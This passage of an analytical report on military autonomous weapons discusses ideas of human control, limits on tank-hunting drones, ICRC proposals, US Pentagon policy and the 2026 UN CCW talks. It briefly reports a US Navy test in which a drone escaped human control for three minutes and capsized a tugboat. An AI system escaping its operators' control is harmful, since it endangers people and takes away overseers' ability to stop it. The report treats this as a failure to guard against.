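Figures from Somalia do not support that claim. Banner and Backbone cites counts by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. In the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. The United States also loosened its targeting rules in this period and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so Maven may have had nothing to do with the increase. But if Maven was protecting civilians,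 other changes outweighed its effect.

### What keeps the human in place

Armies also have selfish reasons to keep people involved. According to Sparrow and Henschke, American doctrine requires a person to authorise C-RAM's shots to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. But they expect the fear of friendly fire to eventually become a reason to use machines instead, since software can track more friendly units than a person can.

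Commanders also want weapons to act as intended. Semafor cites a senior American special operations officer who urged troops to make sure that AI uses violence only where they want it to. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. A commander who has seen such a failure may well insist on a way to stop the weapon, but he may care less about approving each target.

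The law restrains armies in a similar way. It requires a commander to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions, but it does not require somebody to approve each shot. A commander might easily meet this requirement with a weapon that targets submarines, but could hardly do so with one that targets trucks among farms. So the law restricts where an army uses such weapons more than whether it builds them.

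Public opinion can affect a company faster than it affects an army. Hehir counts 1,035 employees of Google and OpenAI among those calling for strong rules on military AI. In 2018, Google left Project Maven after its staff protested. Palantir took over the work, and eight years later the Pentagon was using Maven to prepare targets in Iran.

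## What rules could keep both the benefit and human control?

A rule to keep people in control of weapons has to specify whether they must control each attack, the limits within which a weapon attacks, or only the results. Each choice would permit different weapons. The differences are clearest when comparing a gun that shoots down missiles, a drone that finds and attacks tanks, and a drone that finds and attacks people.

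### Three ideas of human control

The strictest rule would require a person to approve each attack. A tank-hunting drone could still search by itself, but it would have to send back a picture and wait for an answer, so it could not attack if jamming cut the link. The rule is harder to apply to the gun, because its operator may have to approve firing on 30 incoming drones as a group. Whether that satisfies the rule depends on what counts as one attack. The operator has at least seen the 30 drones on a radar screen. If one approval could also cover every tank in a district for days, the rule would forbid very little.

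A person can also approve a target without properly checking it. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender did approve every target. A rule that requires human approval would have to specify what the person sees and how much time they get.

CNA proposes spreading human control across design, planning and use. Engineers find out what the software mistakes for a tank. Planners learn where civilians live and when they travel. A commander chooses the place and the hours, and an operator watches for anything unexpected. A drone may then attack a tank that nobody has approved as a target, but only within limits people have set. CNA cites the Afghan reforms in support.

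The weakness of CNA's idea is that information gets lost between people, as it did at Uruzgan and Minab. An engineer may assume that no commander would send the drone over farmland, while the commander assumes that the engineer tested it on tractors. Both would have exercised some control, but the drone could still kill a farmer. To prevent this, one person would have to check that the limits everyone has set suit each attack.

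Under the third idea, an army may reach its decisions however it likes, as long as somebody is accountable for the results. Heller's standard comes close to this, though he wants proof before the weapon goes into use. This approach is attractive because an army would get no credit for a meaningless approval and could use any weapon that really saved lives. But nobody can judge the results until the weapon has been used. If the rule allowed civilian deaths in at most one attack in 100, an army would need about 300 attacks without a civilian death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its weapon complied. It would also have to count the dead properly, which armies often fail to do.

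| | Gun against missiles | Drone hunting tanks | Drone hunting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Allows it if one approval can cover a group; otherwise forbids automatic fire | Allows it while the link works | Allows it while the link works and a person looks at each target |
| People set limits throughout | Allows it in a sector that the crew has checked for aircraft | Allows it for a few hours where no similar civilian vehicles drive | Allows it, if at all, only where there are no civilians and someone can stop it |
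| People answer for results | Allows it if its record is good | Allows it wherever its record is good | Allows it even in a town if it makes no more mistakes than soldiers |

Requiring approval for every shot would lose the gun's main benefit, speed. Judging only by results would let an army send a people-hunting drone into a real town before knowing how often it is wrong. CNA's approach avoids both problems if the limits are concrete enough for an officer to follow and an investigator to check.

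### Limits on a drone that hunts tanks

States already accept some limits in principle. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* says the experts at the CCW talks concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately. The Department of Defense directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

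For a group of 20 tank-hunting drones, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | Example | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks, but no trucks | Attacks on civilian vehicles that look like military ones |
| Area | One valley with no villages | Attacks on people far from the fighting |
| Duration | Two hours | Harm to civilians who arrive after the commander has checked the area |
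| Number of attacks | Three, then a review | The same mistake over and over |
| Presence of civilians | No launch during the harvest | Misidentification, and deaths of people near a real tank |
| Ability to stop | Recall by radio, and a safe landing if the link fails | An attack that somebody already knows is wrong |

Several of these limits multiply each other's effect. Suppose the drones search *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, *d* civilian vehicles per square kilometre come into view each hour, and the software mistakes a share *q* of them for tanks. The drones should then attack *dATq* civilian vehicles on average. If *d* is 0.2, the area is 50 square kilometres, the search lasts two hours and *q* is 5 per cent, they see 20 civilian vehicles and attack one, on average. Halving both the area and the time reduces the expected number of attacks to 0.25.

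This estimate is only as accurate as the figure for *q*. If local farmers have draped netting over their harvesters, the software might mistake half of the 20 vehicles for tanks and attack ten. Allowing only three attacks would limit the damage to three vehicles, however wrong the test results were. But if a column of 12 tanks appeared, at least nine would get through. The commander could reduce that number by watching the video of the first three attacks and then releasing three more drones.

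A stop button doesn't work when the drone's signal is jammed. Engineers could make a drone land unless it gets new permission every five minutes, but then the enemy could use a jammer to disarm every drone. An army under pressure will probably want to drop this limit before any others.

These limits are much less effective for a drone that targets people, because a soldier can surrender in two seconds, while a tank will usually remain a military target for two hours.

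### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target profile represents people. That would include the ten quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly sent to kill everything they found. A drone that hunts tanks would fall outside the ban even though it kills the crew, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

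The ICRC gives three reasons. First, it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, since they could kill civilians as well as wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, police might start to use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Third, criminals and armed groups could acquire or modify them.

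The argument about surrender is the strongest, because it applies even on a battlefield without civilians. The argument about criminals is weaker, since people who plan a massacre will not obey a treaty, though a ban could still make the weapons scarcer. The ICRC's proposed ban would also forbid a drone that kills only soldiers on a stretch of front that civilians have left, even though the drone might replace shelling that also destroys homes behind the line.

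It would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC regards this as applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander who doesn't know what the software will mistake for a tank, such as the harvesters under netting, can't know how many farmers he is putting at risk.

The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Ordinary law also permits attacks on civilian objects that have become military targets through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to carrying civilians. A person can find out that the soldiers have got off, but an autonomous weapon with a picture of the bus in its target profile may attack it anyway.

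If Ukrainian investigators are right that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks, a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have covered it, while a ban on targeting people would not. A propane tank at a petrol station is an ordinary civilian object. The missile-defence gun would remain legal under all of these proposals as long as its crew could predict and limit its effects, but a drone that hunts ordinary trucks because some of them carry ammunition would not.

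Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, wants similar rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### What the United States requires

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (March 2026). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, said other states see gaps in accountability because the law places duties on states and people, not machines.

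Most American safeguards are in the Pentagon's directive, which is policy and not law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that operators and commanders must be trained in what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The weapon's display must be easy for trained operators to understand. The Pentagon must also test the hardware and software. A crew that met these requirements would have been better prepared than the Patriot operators at Karbala.

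A new autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts certain supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx gun, but a drone that hunts people would need this approval.

It is hard to tell how strict the senior review is in practice. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". After the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that every weapon proposed so far had either not triggered the review or received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous.

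The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Yearly reviews could help civilians because the software changes quickly, but the memorandum's aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An officer who needs drones next month might see a test on civilian vehicles as such a barrier.

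Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked the defence secretary how he would protect American troops and allies if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgment. The same month, Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into federal law. A defence secretary could not change those requirements alone.

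A Pentagon memorandum aims to speed up the approval of weapons used against drones. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days, and officials must treat delay as an operational risk. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Skipping the second review is reasonable when a gun moves from one desert base to another. But if the gun moves to a site beside a busy airport, safety depends on whether an official under orders to hurry recognises the airport as a material change.

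The version of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" fits all of this. Under it, a commander can sensibly require less approval for a missile-defence gun than for a drone over a town, but an outsider has no way to show that a particular level was inappropriate. An outsider could show that a limit like those in the table had been broken, because an investigator can check whether a drone flew for two hours or six.

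### Could the law require an autonomous weapon?

CNA raised a legal version of the civilian-protection argument in 2018. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A commander with two equally effective weapons should use the one he expects to harm fewer civilians. So if an army has shown that its autonomous weapon harms fewer civilians, using it could become a legal duty. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

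Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks near a village. He expects artillery to kill four civilians and an autonomous drone to kill one. If those are his only options and an attack is lawful, the argument for using the autonomous drone is persuasive. But he may also have a drone whose operator approves each shot, which he expects to kill 0.5 civilians on average, or be able to wait until the tanks have moved away from the village, when he expects to kill nobody. His duty is to take the feasible option that is safest for civilians. The autonomous drone will be that option only in some circumstances, such as when jamming has cut the link between the other drone and its operator and the tanks are already firing.

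The word "feasible" limits the duty further. An army with 50 such drones may keep them for more dangerous places, and an army that owns none may legally use something else. Lawyers had a similar debate about guided bombs, and the usual answer was that the law does not require them in every attack.

Critics can also point out that the same duty requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This is much harder with a drone that nobody can recall. A commander might still launch it if he expected fewer deaths overall, but he would have to count the cases in which an operator would have noticed a child and stopped the attack.

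The bigger obstacle is the lack of evidence, since no armed force has published a fair comparison. The duty also applies to each attack separately, so it does not stop an army from attacking more often.

If states ban drones that hunt people and someone later proves that these drones spare civilians, the ban would forbid what might otherwise be a required precaution. Supporters of a ban can point out that the CCW already prohibits blinding lasers, even though blinding a soldier is arguably less terrible than killing him with a bullet. States could also revisit the ban if the evidence changed, since the CCW holds a review conference every five years. The burden of proof would then fall on the state that wants the weapon, which is where Heller also places it.

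Russia, by contrast, uses the possible benefit to argue against new rules. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, its delegate said that autonomous weapons already offer big advantages for complying with humanitarian law and that he saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. He added that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. But the possibility that some autonomous weapons spare civilians doesn't justify leaving the others unregulated.

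### The expert text of September 2026

The CCW's group of experts adopted its text by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work. The text is a set of elements for a possible instrument and is not binding. Its most useful part may be the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose its makers designed it for. On that reading, an army could not avoid the label by telling operators to approve each shot while keeping a fully automatic mode in the software.

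Delegates also argued about the wording of the definition, under which a weapon that attacks only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people does not count as autonomous. Pakistan, the ICRC and several others wanted "group of specific targets" instead. According to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended the talks, Pakistan feared that an army could describe a group by its appearance, such as men in uniform with weapons, and then claim that people had already chosen the targets. A farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool might fit that description.

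The final text kept the other phrase instead of the one Pakistan's side wanted. In den Bosch's explanation largely closes the loophole that the campaigner considers open, because he said that the people carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves. On his reading, as in the American directive, a particular formation counts as a specific group but a category of targets does not. How much this helps will depend on whether states accept his reading when they draft the instrument.

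States had a similar dispute over changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea favoured the new order. Egypt objected that, under the new wording, a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to a machine. Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

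Ireland and Norway then secured an additional sentence, under which people must judge what measures the law requires and carry them out, however an army exercises control. That addition probably matters more than the word order. A commander could not rely on a safety device alone if the circumstances also required a smaller search area or a way to stop the attack.

Other changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others. In August the ICRC had called the requirements for predictability and reliability essential. In den Bosch says the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated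 effects in different circumstances, so part of the idea remains. But losing traceability would make investigations harder, because investigators need a record of what the software detected to find out why a weapon attacked a farmer.

The text also leaves out the ICRC's proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Austria said the outcome fell "quite below our expectations" because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers only to duties that each state already has.

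Even a much stronger version would not have applied to Lavender or to the missiles that hit the school in Minab, because people approved those targets. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system and updating the definition to match. That would bring software such as Maven under review, but a definition that covers every database and map in a headquarters might be too broad to enforce.

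### What the November conference decided

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked states to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

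Because one objection can block a decision, the states compromised. The group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, Anews reports. A binding protocol remains possible. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

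Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

The experts start with an agreed definition, which they lacked for a decade. But opponents can still block binding rules in 2028, and delay could make agreement harder as more armies come to depend on the weapons. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if talks under the CCW failed. The United States, Russia and Israel could not veto such a treaty, but they could refuse to join. Countries that do join can later leave, as several European states recently left the landmine ban because they feel threatened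 by Russia.
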